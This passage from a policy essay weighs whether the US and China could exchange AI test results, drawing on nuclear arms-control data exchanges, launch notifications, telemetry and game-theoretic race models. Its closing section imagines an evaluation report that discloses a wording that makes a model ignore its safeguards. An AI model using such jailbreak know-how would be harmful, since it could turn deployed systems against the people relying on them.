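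Each of his three steps assumes more about rivals than the one before. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do whatever others did. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. In the third, democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

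The second of Amodei's three steps is the one that uses up a national lead, because American companies would slow down together and Chinese companies might not. Amodei thinks a coordinated slowdown could preserve the lead. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) reports that he insists China must not overtake the United States and its allies. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that he also accepts that the lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down.

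ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind. If American progress stopped for a year and Chinese progress continued as before, China would lead by about five months. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese progress would slow too, because much of it comes from following American work. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help. ChinaTalk expects limits on American computing power to reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

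Parrack has a different reason for thinking the United States can risk slowing down. He agrees that its research lead is only a few months, but estimates that it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. With that advantage, the United States could slow down, lose some ground and still recover.

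If Parrack is right, capability tests alone don't show how much time a leader can spare. Washington might see two nearly equal models in a shared evaluation and conclude that it had no time to spare, when much of its time to spare came from its data centres. Governments would need figures for chips as well as test scores.

### Washington's efforts to keep the lead

American officials already believe they are ahead, and so far they mostly treat the lead as something to protect. Trump rejected the calls to slow down in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari. Bessent argued in November that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which implies that giving up any of it would be unsafe. He did not propose going slower, even though he told CNBC that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own set of AI chips, as AsiaOne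 reported.

The United States is using chip export policy to prolong its lead while avoiding a fight with China over it. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a digest of Straits Times and CNA reports. Trump had put off tougher limits, and remarked that nobody would want to insult China just before going there. He also suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could be sold to China in two or three years, once better ones existed.

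It is hard to say how much of this follows from being ahead. A government that thought it was behind might also restrict chips, and would certainly not volunteer to slow down. But the officials' statements show that believing it is ahead isn't enough to make a government give up some of that lead for safety. It must also think its own models are a serious danger.

Some people who do think so also want to prolong the lead. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic urged policymakers to tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation so that democracies could establish a "commanding lead". This is consistent with Amodei's proposal, since a longer lead gives more time to spend. But Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. If Beijing took more risks or prepared sabotage in response, the extra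 months would be less safe than they seemed.

### A model of when a leader would stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models the leader's choice in a contest between two states to build superintelligence. Each state can race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, or pause, which carries none. A state that pauses while its rival races falls back by 0.15 on the model's capability-gap scale. It can still win, so pausing in this model is more like developing slowly and safely than like giving up the technology.

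The result depends on how bad each state thinks a disaster would be relative to how good a safe win would be. A ratio of 1 means the harm and the benefit are equal. The table gives the lowest ratio at which each state would pause, calculated from Roussel and colleagues' formulas for a case in which the loser gets nothing and a small lead matters a lot.

| Capability gap | Leader pauses if its rival does | Leader pauses even if its rival races | Trailing state pauses if the leader does |
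| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | Any cost | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Any cost | Any cost | 3.9 |

As the gap grows, the leader needs less fear of disaster to pause, while the trailing state needs more. Suppose both rate the harm from disaster at 2. If they are level, each will pause if it expects the other to. With a gap of 0.1, the trailing state would race even if the leader paused, so the leader races too. With a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses alone. Pausing lowers its chance of winning from 88 to 62 per cent, but cuts the risk of disaster from 15 to about 6 per cent. In this example, a modest lead is therefore worse for safety than a large lead or none.

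Roussel and colleagues find that uncertainty makes pausing easier. If a lead counts for half as much, a state that is level with its rival would pause alone once the cost reaches about 2.2, rather than 8.9. The parameter they vary measures how much luck affects the race, like decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one side always wins. For a leader far in front, more luck makes pausing slightly harder, because it makes the lead less secure.

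They do not model uncertainty about the gap itself, and only conjecture that it would make a moratorium more stable. Their formulas suggest that whether it does depends on how much the leader fears disaster. Take a leader that thinks the gap is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, facing a rival that will race regardless. If the leader puts the harm from a disaster at 2, it pauses while unsure and races only if it learns that the gap is 0, so information can only make it less careful. If it puts the harm at 0.5, it races while unsure and pauses only if it learns that the gap is 0.4. A shared evaluation might therefore do more good with a leader that is fairly relaxed about AI than with one that is worried.

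### Far ahead, narrowly ahead, or less far ahead than expected

A leader that finds it is several years ahead has the most room to be cautious, because it can test its models for months without much risk of losing first place. The American troop cuts after 1945 suggest that governments sometimes relax when they feel secure. But a leader this far ahead also has the least need to compromise. It would probably be careful with its own systems and reluctant to accept any limit that let its rival catch up.

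If ChinaTalk's estimate is right, the United States is only narrowly ahead. Confirming a six-month lead would give it a little time for testing, though perhaps less than its laboratories want. It would also give Washington a reason to hurry, for the reasons given in the race models. But a government that expects to lose its lead soon may prefer to settle terms now, while it still has something to offer. Roussel and colleagues' model has only one round, so it can't represent that incentive.

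The third case is a leader that discovers it has overestimated its lead. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. That October, a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised against rushing to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, partly in the hope that American restraint would set an example. In January 1950, Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead. The Soviet test had set off the debate over the hydrogen bomb, but it was not the only cause of his decision, since the communist victory in China had also alarmed Washington.

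Americans reacted similarly, though less dramatically, to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Trump called the Chinese company's success a wake-up call for American industry, and within days Amodei published an essay arguing that it made export controls more important. Neither man treated the smaller lead as a reason to slow down. An exchange of test results could cause a similar shock if unreleased Chinese models turned out to be better than Washington believed. Regular exchanges would at least reveal changes gradually, since a lead that shrank by a month between two tests would be less alarming than one that seemed to shrink by four years in a day.

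## What data exchanges and notifications did under arms agreements

Beginning in the Soviet period, the United States and Russia have told each other more about their most dangerous weapons than any other two rivals have. They have done this through data exchanges and notifications. In a data exchange, each side gives the other agreed figures about its forces at fixed intervals. In a notification, one side tells the other when a specified event occurs, such as a missile launch.

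The table lists the main agreements. Three of them (the Vienna Document, the conventional forces treaty and Open Skies) also included other countries.

| Agreement | What each side handed over | How often | How the others could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALT I (1972) | No totals for its land-based missiles | Never | Their own satellites and other sensors |
| SALT II (1979) | Totals for ten categories of launchers, missiles and bombers | Once, with regular updates planned | Their own satellites and other sensors |
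| Launch notification agreement (1988) | Date, launch area and impact area of each long-range missile launch | At least 24 hours before a launch | Early-warning satellites and radar |
| Vienna Document (1990, later revised) | Units, troops, major equipment and military plans | Yearly, with notice of large exercises | Inspections and visits to bases |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty (1990) | Tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, by unit and place | Yearly, with notice of changes | Inspections at short notice |
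| START I (1991) | Numbers, locations and technical details of long-range nuclear forces, and data from most missile tests | Every six months, with notices in between | A dozen types of inspection, and satellites |
| Open Skies (1992) | Access for foreign aircraft to photograph its territory | Flights up to a yearly quota | All members could obtain the photographs |
| New START (2010) | Much the same figures as START I, the actual number of warheads, and data from a few missile tests | Every six months, with notices in between | Up to 18 inspections a year, and satellites |

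### Limits without agreed figures

SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers on each side without listing the numbers. The Soviet delegation never supplied its own figures, so both sides worked from American estimates of Soviet forces. General Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior Soviet officer at the talks, once asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet diplomats, who, as civilians, were not supposed to know about them.

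The freeze was still workable, because missile silos are large and take many months to build. Each side counted the other's silos by satellite and promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide weapons from them.

In SALT II, seven years later, the Soviet Union finally gave its own figures. It declared 2,504 launchers and bombers, and the United States declared 2,283. The chief Soviet negotiator reportedly said that this had repealed 400 years of Russian history. The totals were close to what American intelligence already believed, so their main use was to give both sides a shared baseline for agreeing later on whether a force had grown. The US Senate never approved the treaty, and the regular updates never began.

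### Notice of a missile launch

A test missile can look like the start of an attack to a radar crew in another country. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow notify each other before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, using the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers they had agreed to set up in 1987. Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst quoted in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), said advance notice lets each side's warning system track the missile with less risk of mistaking it for a nuclear attack. The recipient learns where and roughly when the missile will fly, but almost nothing about how good it is.

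A launch notification has to reach the radar operators who will see the launch. In January 1995, Russian operators detected a large rocket rising from Norway. The Norwegian government had announced a scientific launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the operators, and officials activated the briefcase that President Boris Yeltsin would have used to order a nuclear strike. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way if a foreign ministry received a warning and did not pass it on.

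### Armies in Europe

In the first exchange under the conventional forces treaty, in November 1990, Soviet figures were lower than Western governments had expected. This was partly because Moscow had moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Ural Mountains, outside the area the treaty covered. It had also transferred three army divisions to the navy and claimed that their equipment didn't count. Western governments delayed ratification until the Soviet Union agreed in June 1991 to count it. The exchange raised suspicion at first, but it also gave both sides a precise list to argue about. By late 1995 the members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

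The Vienna Document, a political commitment rather than a treaty, shows how states can manage what they report. Members must invite foreign observers to any exercise involving at least 13,000 troops. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 for their Zapad exercise in 2017, while some Western estimates were several times higher. If governments agreed on a threshold for reporting dangerous AI models, many models might score just below it.

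*Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) cited the Vienna Document as an arrangement that had kept reducing military risks in Europe even after relations between Washington and Moscow soured. The document worked less well in 2022. On 11 February, Ukraine used its procedure for unusual military activity to ask Russia why Russian forces were massing near the border. Russia did not answer within the required 48 hours and invaded on 24 February. It later stopped sending its yearly data under the document.

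Open Skies flights gave smaller members of the treaty photographs they could not have taken themselves. The flights were also useful to the United States, even though it had better satellites, because it could show the photographs to allies and adversaries without exposing its own intelligence methods. According to Egel and Vaynman, information from the flights was critical to the American response to Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, according to *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* by Arbatova, Perkovich and van Hooft (2024).

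### New START in practice

New START is the fullest recent example of a working data exchange. From February 2018 it limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It replaced START I, which had expired in December 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018), the negotiators wanted the new procedures to be "simplified, and made less costly".

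New START required the United States and Russia to report their forces within 45 days after the treaty took effect in February 2011 and to update the figures every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). Between updates, they notified each other of individual changes. For example, if Russia moved a missile from its silo to a storage site, it had to tell the United States, and American analysts would subtract the missile's warheads from the deployed total.

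The number of warheads is the hardest figure to check from outside. Suppose a submarine has 16 missiles, each of which can carry up to six warheads. Satellite images can show the 16 hatches, but analysts would have to allow for anything from 16 to 96 warheads. Under New START, each side received the other's warhead total for each submarine base and missile base, and its inspectors could then check that total. When inspectors arrived at a base, the hosts told them how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains, but the number had to remain visible.

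Inspectors could do this up to ten times a year, so they saw only a small sample of the missiles. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the risk of being caught could still deter a side from declaring a false number. The treaty allowed eight more inspections a year of non-deployed weapons and of sites where weapons had been dismantled or converted.

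The United States and Russia had sent more than 1,000 notices under New START by August 2011, according to the Arms Control Association, and more than 2,200 by the following spring, according to the State Department. By early 2023 the total was above 25,000, or between five and six a day. Each side also used all 18 of its inspections in the first year. The State Department's 2012 *New START Treaty Implementation Update* described the result as "a very detailed picture" of both forces.

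In March 2012 the United States declared 1,737 deployed warheads and Russia 1,492. Russia was already below the limit of 1,550 that would apply from February 2018, while the United States was above it. The Russian figure fell to 1,400 in September 2013 and then rose to 1,796 in September 2016, two and a half years after Russia had seized Crimea. The increase of almost 400 warheads, which might have looked like the start of an arms race, came while Russia was bringing new missiles and submarines into service before retiring all of the old ones. Both governments knew that Russia had to be back under the limit by February 2018, and it declared 1,444 when the limit took effect.

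The data could not settle a dispute over which launchers and bombers counted toward the limits, even though both sides knew how many there were. The United States said that it had met the limits too, partly by converting some submarine launchers and bombers so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not accept all of the conversions. It argued that the United States was 101 over the limit because Washington had wrongly excluded 56 Trident launchers, 41 B-52H bombers, and four silos that it classed as training facilities, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

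### Telemetry

Telemetry, the performance data that a missile transmits during a test flight, is the closest precedent for sharing AI test results. It shows how well a weapon works, while most of the figures described so far were numbers of weapons.

Sensors on the missile measure acceleration, fuel use, the separation of its stages and the like, and a radio sends the readings to engineers on the ground. Foreign ships, aircraft and listening posts can record the same signal. Analysts can use the readings to work out how much a missile can carry. Suppose they know that a stage produces 300,000 newtons of thrust, and the readings show an acceleration of 30 metres per second squared just before the fuel runs out. Dividing the thrust by the acceleration gives a mass of 10,000 kilograms. If the empty stage accounts for 3,000 kilograms, the missile is carrying 7,000 kilograms.

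A country can encrypt the signal to stop its rival from reading it. SALT II allowed encryption unless it impeded verification of the treaty. It did not require either side to hand over test data, although Egel and Vaynman write that the Soviet Union violated it by encrypting test data that it was supposed to share. The two governments disagreed about how much data each side needed to check compliance. Soviet officials asked the Americans which readings they were missing. The Americans were reluctant to answer because a precise list would have shown what their listening posts could and could not pick up.

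START I went much further. It required each side to broadcast the readings from nearly all of its missile tests without encrypting or jamming them, and then to hand over the recordings with the information needed to interpret them. Unlabelled measurements are almost useless, much as an AI test score means little without details of the model's time limit and tools.

Verifying START I required telemetry from missile tests. The treaty gave each type of missile a fixed number of warheads rather than counting those actually on each missile. If a type counted as ten and a test showed eleven separate releases, the agreed number was probably too low. Test data also helped to check the treaty's limit on the total weight that Soviet missiles could carry and its requirement to distinguish new types of missile from modified old ones.

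New START counted actual warheads and let inspectors look at them. It had no limit on the weight that missiles could carry, so the United States could verify it without telemetry. Russia also had a reason to share less telemetry. It was testing new missiles, while the United States was mostly retesting models that had been in service for decades, so an exchange that looked equal would have taught Washington more than Moscow. In December 2009 Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, said that if the Americans wanted data about Russian missiles, they should provide data about their missile defences.

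The compromise kept telemetry exchange mainly as a gesture of openness. By mutual agreement, the two sides exchanged data on an equal number of launches, up to five a year. They normally discussed launches from the previous calendar year. Each side chose which of its own launches to report, so Russia could keep the data on its newest missiles to itself.

If two governments copied this arrangement for AI, each might hand over full results for a few older models it chose. Testers could compare methods, but neither side would learn much about the other's best system. Copying START I would mean reporting nearly every test of every advanced model, and the tools and computing power used. That would reveal far more, including many results unrelated to safety.

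Missile telemetry was also easier to check than AI test scores would be. The rival could often record the broadcast and compare it with the tape it received later, and it could watch the flight on radar. An unreleased AI model running inside a company's data centre gives off no comparable signal, so a rival would have to trust the reported score or take part in the test.

Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2020), in *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control*, proposed something closer to an AI evaluation. Russia feared that American interceptors in Europe, which the United States said were meant to stop Iranian missiles, might also be able to stop Russian ones. Acton and colleagues suggested inviting Russia to watch one test of each of two types of interceptor and measure their top speed with its own instruments. Russia would learn only the top speed, which was directly relevant to its fear and which, they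 argued, would not help it defeat the interceptors. The plan shows how a leader might reveal performance to reassure a rival, but the two governments have not tried it, so nobody knows whether Russia would have believed that later interceptors were no faster.

### What stopped and what survived

The New START exchange stopped in stages. The two sides suspended inspections in the spring of 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. In August 2022 Russia told the United States that it was temporarily closing its sites to inspectors. According to TASS's *FACTBOX*, Russia said Western sanctions over Ukraine had made it nearly impossible for its inspectors to fly to the United States, get transit visas or pay for services there. Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty.

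On 28 February 2023 Russia sent formal notice and stopped providing data and notifications under the treaty. The United States withheld its own six-monthly update from 1 March and its notifications from 1 June. It also withheld telemetry and suspended Russian inspections, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The exchange, which had taken years to negotiate, ended within about three months of the suspension because each side would share only if the other did.

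Russia said it would still respect the limits. This was hard to check because its last declaration, in September 2022, had listed 1,549 warheads, one below the maximum. By the end of 2024, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits that year. It thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year, but did not consider this a threat to American security. It added that data and inspections would have reduced its uncertainty but not removed it.

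Losing the data therefore left Washington with less precise information, but it did not cause a sudden scare or an obvious build-up. Both governments still had satellites, and both still said they were observing the limits. The period was also short compared with the years it takes to develop a new missile, so some effects may not have appeared yet.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump praised the idea, but Washington gave no official reply. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer made sense, and pointed to China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range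 nuclear weapons (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). By August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals (Коммерсантъ, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

Launch notices continued after New START expired because the 1988 agreement that covers them is separate from the treaty. The Kremlin said that it had notified the United States of Russia's test of its large new Sarmat missile on 12 May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Russia tests long-range missile after US nuclear treaty expires*. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that such messages go automatically through the Russian risk reduction centre, according to Mail.ru's *Россия уведомила США и другие страны об испытаниях «Сармата»*.

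China has no such arrangement with the United States. In July 2026 it fired a strategic missile from a submarine only hours after notifying several Pacific countries. The next month, 41 states including the United States called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, rejected the statement and said geopolitics should not "hijack" his country's goodwill in giving notice, according to *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches* (Gokce, 2026).

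Russia's foreign ministry called the same proposal for a general rule unrealistic and muddled. It added that the demand did not concern Russia, which still takes part in bilateral notifications with the United States and in the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary international arrangement for missile launches, according to Lenta.ru's *Стала известна реакция России на предложение США сообщать о запусках ракет* (2026).

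The notices have probably lasted because they take little effort, reveal little, and protect the sender as much as the recipient. A country that tests a missile doesn't want its rival to mistake the test for an attack. Warnings about escaped AI agents could also protect both sides. But a country usually knows about its own missile launches well in advance, whereas it might learn of an AI accident only after its rival has noticed the damage.

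### Whether exchange caused calm

Relations between Washington and Moscow largely determined whether they exchanged data. Most of the agreements in the table date from periods when relations were improving, and several came as the Cold War ended. Egel and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union had long resisted inspections, partly because its leaders feared that openness to Western audiences would weaken the Soviet system's authority at home. Soviet leaders changed their minds in the mid-1980s. Russia stopped exchanging data in 2022 and 2023 mainly because of Ukraine and Western support for it, not because of anything in the exchanged figures.

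Egel and Vaynman argue that arms control can work even when relations are bad. Their main example is the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, which they say the two sides negotiated amid great tension. That was true when talks began in 1981, but by the time of signing, President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had met twice and come close to agreeing on much larger cuts. The treaty therefore also supports the view that arms control works only when relations are good.

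New START is better evidence that an exchange can continue after relations worsen. The United States and Russia kept exchanging data and allowing inspections after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and they extended the treaty in 2021 when relations were poor. But the exchange ended during the largest war in Europe since 1945, so it is hard to argue that twelve years of detailed and mostly reliable information about nuclear forces made the two governments less hostile in general.

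A more modest claim is that the data improved planning. General John Hyten, then the commander of American nuclear forces, testified in 2019 that New START gave him a view into Russian forces and that its limits made their future size predictable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). The data exchange showed planners what Russia had, and the limits let them work out what it could have in a few years. The worst-case planning of the 1960s was about future forces, so a count of existing missiles could not have fixed it.

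The 1987 treaty also corrected an American overestimate, though not everyone accepted the correction. American agencies had disagreed about how many SS-20 missiles the Soviet Union kept in storage. The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20s in all, far below the highest American estimate. Some senators took the difference as a sign that Moscow was hiding missiles, but the inspections and the destruction of the declared missiles made this harder to believe. An American official who had overestimated Chinese AI might likewise take a low test score as a sign that China was hiding its capabilities.

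It is hard to name a weapons programme that either country cancelled because of a figure in an exchange. The figures may still have discouraged planners from proposing some programmes, which would leave little trace. The weapons that the exchanges left out offer a rough comparison. Russia declared the exact number of its long-range warheads, while the Pentagon could say only that Russia had "up to 2,000" shorter-range ones. American officials have complained about the shorter-range weapons for years, perhaps partly because they don't know the number. But no treaty limits these weapons either, so the effect of missing information can't be separated from the effect of missing limits.

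### From counted weapons to a moving gap

A limit gives each declared figure a clear meaning. When Russia declared 1,796 warheads in 2016, American officials could compare the number with the limit the treaty would soon impose. If Chinese and American officials exchanged AI scores without agreeing on limits, each side could compare the other's score only with its own. A sudden jump in the Chinese score would then show only that China was catching up, and the Americans would have no deadline by which to expect the score to fall.

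Acton and colleagues have proposed that the United States and Russia privately tell each other twice a year how many of certain sea-launched missiles they have deployed, without agreeing to limit them. They hoped this would stop either side from overestimating the other and building more in response. They thought the security risk would be minimal, partly because the exchange would not reveal any capability that the other side did not already know about. That reason doesn't apply to unreleased AI models, because their scores might reveal an unknown capability.

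Most of the American and Soviet exchanges were also between forces of similar size. In 2012 the United States had 245 more deployed warheads than Russia, but each could have destroyed the other many times over, so neither learned that it was losing. The nuclear relationship with China is more like the AI race, because one side is well behind. The two larger powers have roughly 4,000 warheads each, while Fox News reported a projection that China would have about 1,000 by 2030. China has never joined an exchange of this kind, and for years it said it would discuss arms control only after the United States and Russia had made deep cuts.

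That position may be softening. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, and Xi's statement omitted the usual demand for deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The three governments set out no practical steps. Trump said the same day that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his. Similarly, a state trailing in AI could ask the leader to slow down or sell it chips as a condition of showing how far behind it is.

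AI also changes much faster than a nuclear arsenal. New START's updates came every six months, and neither side could build or dismantle a large part of its force in that time. If ChinaTalk's estimate that China trails by six to seven months is right, China could reach today's American level in about the time between two AI exchanges on the same schedule. The two governments could report more often, but each extra report would also give the trailing state more current information about the level it had to match.

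## When transparency costs the discloser its security

The United States could tell Russia how many missile submarines it had without making them easier to sink, because the number did not show where they were at sea. Other disclosures are more dangerous. If an inspector checking a factory for banned missiles also notices how to cut off its power, the host has proved its honesty but become easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff. They think it is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so would save both sides money.

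### When no level of access works

In one model, a state promises not to arm and another checks that it keeps the promise. Suppose the promise earns the first state benefits worth $100 million, which it loses if it is caught arming in secret. A secret attempt costs $5 million and has a 10 per cent chance of producing a weapon worth $300 million. If failed attempts are never detected, the state can expect $115 million from trying: a 10 per cent chance of $300 million, plus a 90 per cent chance of keeping its $100 million, minus the cost. That is more than it gets by keeping its promise, so it will cheat. If monitors catch one failed attempt in six, the expected value falls to $100 million and the state gains nothing by cheating.

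Monitors need to watch a more skilled state more closely. If the state has a 20 per cent chance of success, they need to catch about 44 per cent of failed attempts, by the same formula.

Satellites and spies can sometimes detect enough from outside for two states to make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the first state has to let monitors in. The more the monitors see, the more their government could gain by attacking or by building the right countermeasure, and beyond some point it would rather do either than keep the deal. Suppose that in this example the point comes when monitors see enough to catch 30 per cent of attempts. A deal is then possible with the less skilled state, but no level of access would work with the more skilled one.

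Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could add inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Distrust alone therefore can't explain why states fail to agree.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing international inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, think Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors because he feared a coup. The United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Inspectors had good reason to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work,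 but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the tradeoff between transparency and security, Iraq would have opened up and there would have been no war. This is the least certain part of their argument, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998 and Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

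Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships by treaty but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on it and the treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, so limiting air forces would have required inspectors inside the factories. Allied inspectors had done this in defeated Germany, with some success, but Britain refused to accept the same. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far British stocks of war material had run down, and its political head spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain worried about its friends finding this out as well as its enemies, because it had promised to defend France against a German attack and might no longer look able to.

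During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union made arms control deals when satellites could verify compliance, or when inspectors could verify it without learning much else. Coe and Vaynman argue that President Johnson's proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 because satellites were not yet good enough to monitor it, and that SALT I succeeded because they had improved. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because the missiles were small and mobile. The United States first demanded access at any time and place, then realised that it could not let Soviet inspectors into its own factories on those terms. It later proposed inspecting only one missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type, but not how the permitted ones worked.

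Soviet leaders changed their minds about the danger of inspections, deciding that their generals were resisting them mainly to hide incompetence and bureaucratic excess. The severity of the tradeoff between transparency and security is therefore partly a matter of opinion, and officials who dislike a deal for other reasons can always say that it would expose secrets.

### Secrecy as protection for the weaker side

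Acton (2012), in *Transparency and Strategic Stability*, argued that because nuclear weapons will exist for some time, states should make sure that openness doesn't set off an arms build-up or make nuclear use more likely. He disagreed with supporters of nuclear disarmament, who often assume that more openness makes everyone safer.

Transparency could make a weak state less secure. Suppose a country has 20 missiles, but its rival thinks it may have as many as 100 hidden in tunnels. The rival can't plan a surprise attack with any confidence. If the country lets inspectors confirm that it has only 20 and see where they are, the rival might think it could destroy them all. The country would then have to build more missiles, or prepare to fire the ones it has at the first sign of an attack. *Truth or Dare* (Oliker, Stärk and colleagues, 2023) says that a weaker country has nothing to gain from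 revealing its weaknesses.

For decades, China relied on secrecy to protect its nuclear force. The Carnegie Moscow Center argued that a Chinese force as small as most people believed could retaliate after a nuclear attack only if China had hidden reserves of missiles.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese contributor to the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, wrote that it led some foreign scholars to overestimate China's arsenal and therefore to oppose further cuts in their own countries' weapons. China's arsenal has since grown, and some American officials now assume that Beijing has dropped its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and wants as many as the United States has. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) describes this as possible but not necessarily the most likely outcome.

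Oliker and colleagues think secrecy can keep the peace when it makes rivals overestimate a state and act more carefully, but is dangerous when rivals suspect it hides weakness. Overestimation is also risky because a rival may respond by building more weapons, as the United States did during the missile gap.

A weak state may become more open as it grows stronger. *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports Wu's view that China might move from secrecy towards reassurance once it is confident its arsenal could survive an attack. *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, from the same organization, finds a possible hint of this in China's first arms control white paper in 20 years.

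### Better monitoring is also better spying

New technology can make inspections more accurate without making states more willing to accept them. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) judges a monitoring tool by whether it works from outside the monitored state, whether its user can prove what it did and did not collect, and how it affects what that state can hide.

Small satellites do well on this test because they photograph military bases with or without a treaty. Tools that need the host's cooperation are harder to accept. The host can fix a camera's direction and resolution, but it can't stop a human inspector from looking around or check what the inspector remembers. Vaynman expects AI to make agreements less likely when states use it to analyse what monitors collect. The host wouldn't know what the software could find in the data, and to prove that it had found nothing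 else, the monitoring state would have to reveal how the software worked.

Wu gives an example of what analysts can learn by combining harmless facts. In December 2010, local media in Shaoguan, a city in southern China, reported that city leaders had visited a newly arrived military unit, number 96166. Foreign observers already knew that this was a missile brigade, so they learned from the article where it had moved. AI software could search for connections like this across millions of documents.

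### What an AI result would expose

A simple exchange of AI scores sets no limits that either side could break, so there is no minimum that monitors must see. But the exchange could still reveal something a rival could use.

Suppose Beijing shares an evaluation report on one of its best models. It reports that the model solved 70 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems, which helps Washington rank the model but gives it nothing to attack. Beijing also reports that the model found 12 serious flaws in software used by Chinese power companies. American hackers could exploit any that the companies had not yet repaired, and even the name of the software would tell them where to look. Finally, the report includes a way of wording requests that makes the model ignore its safeguards. If Chinese hospitals use the model, an attacker might be able to turn it against them.

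The last page lists the chips the model needed to reach its scores. If most of them were American, Washington would learn how much Chinese progress depended on chips it could cut off, and could tighten export controls where they would hurt most.

A rival can learn where it stands from the score on the first page, while the other pages could help it do damage. Beijing could remove those pages and still share the score. But sharing only the score can still hurt the discloser. British officials thought it dangerous to reveal how little Britain had in stock, even though this would have disclosed only quantities. If Chinese leaders had been bargaining as though their models were nearly level with American ones, a low score would weaken their position, much as Gilpatric's 1961 speech on American nuclear superiority ended Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missiles.

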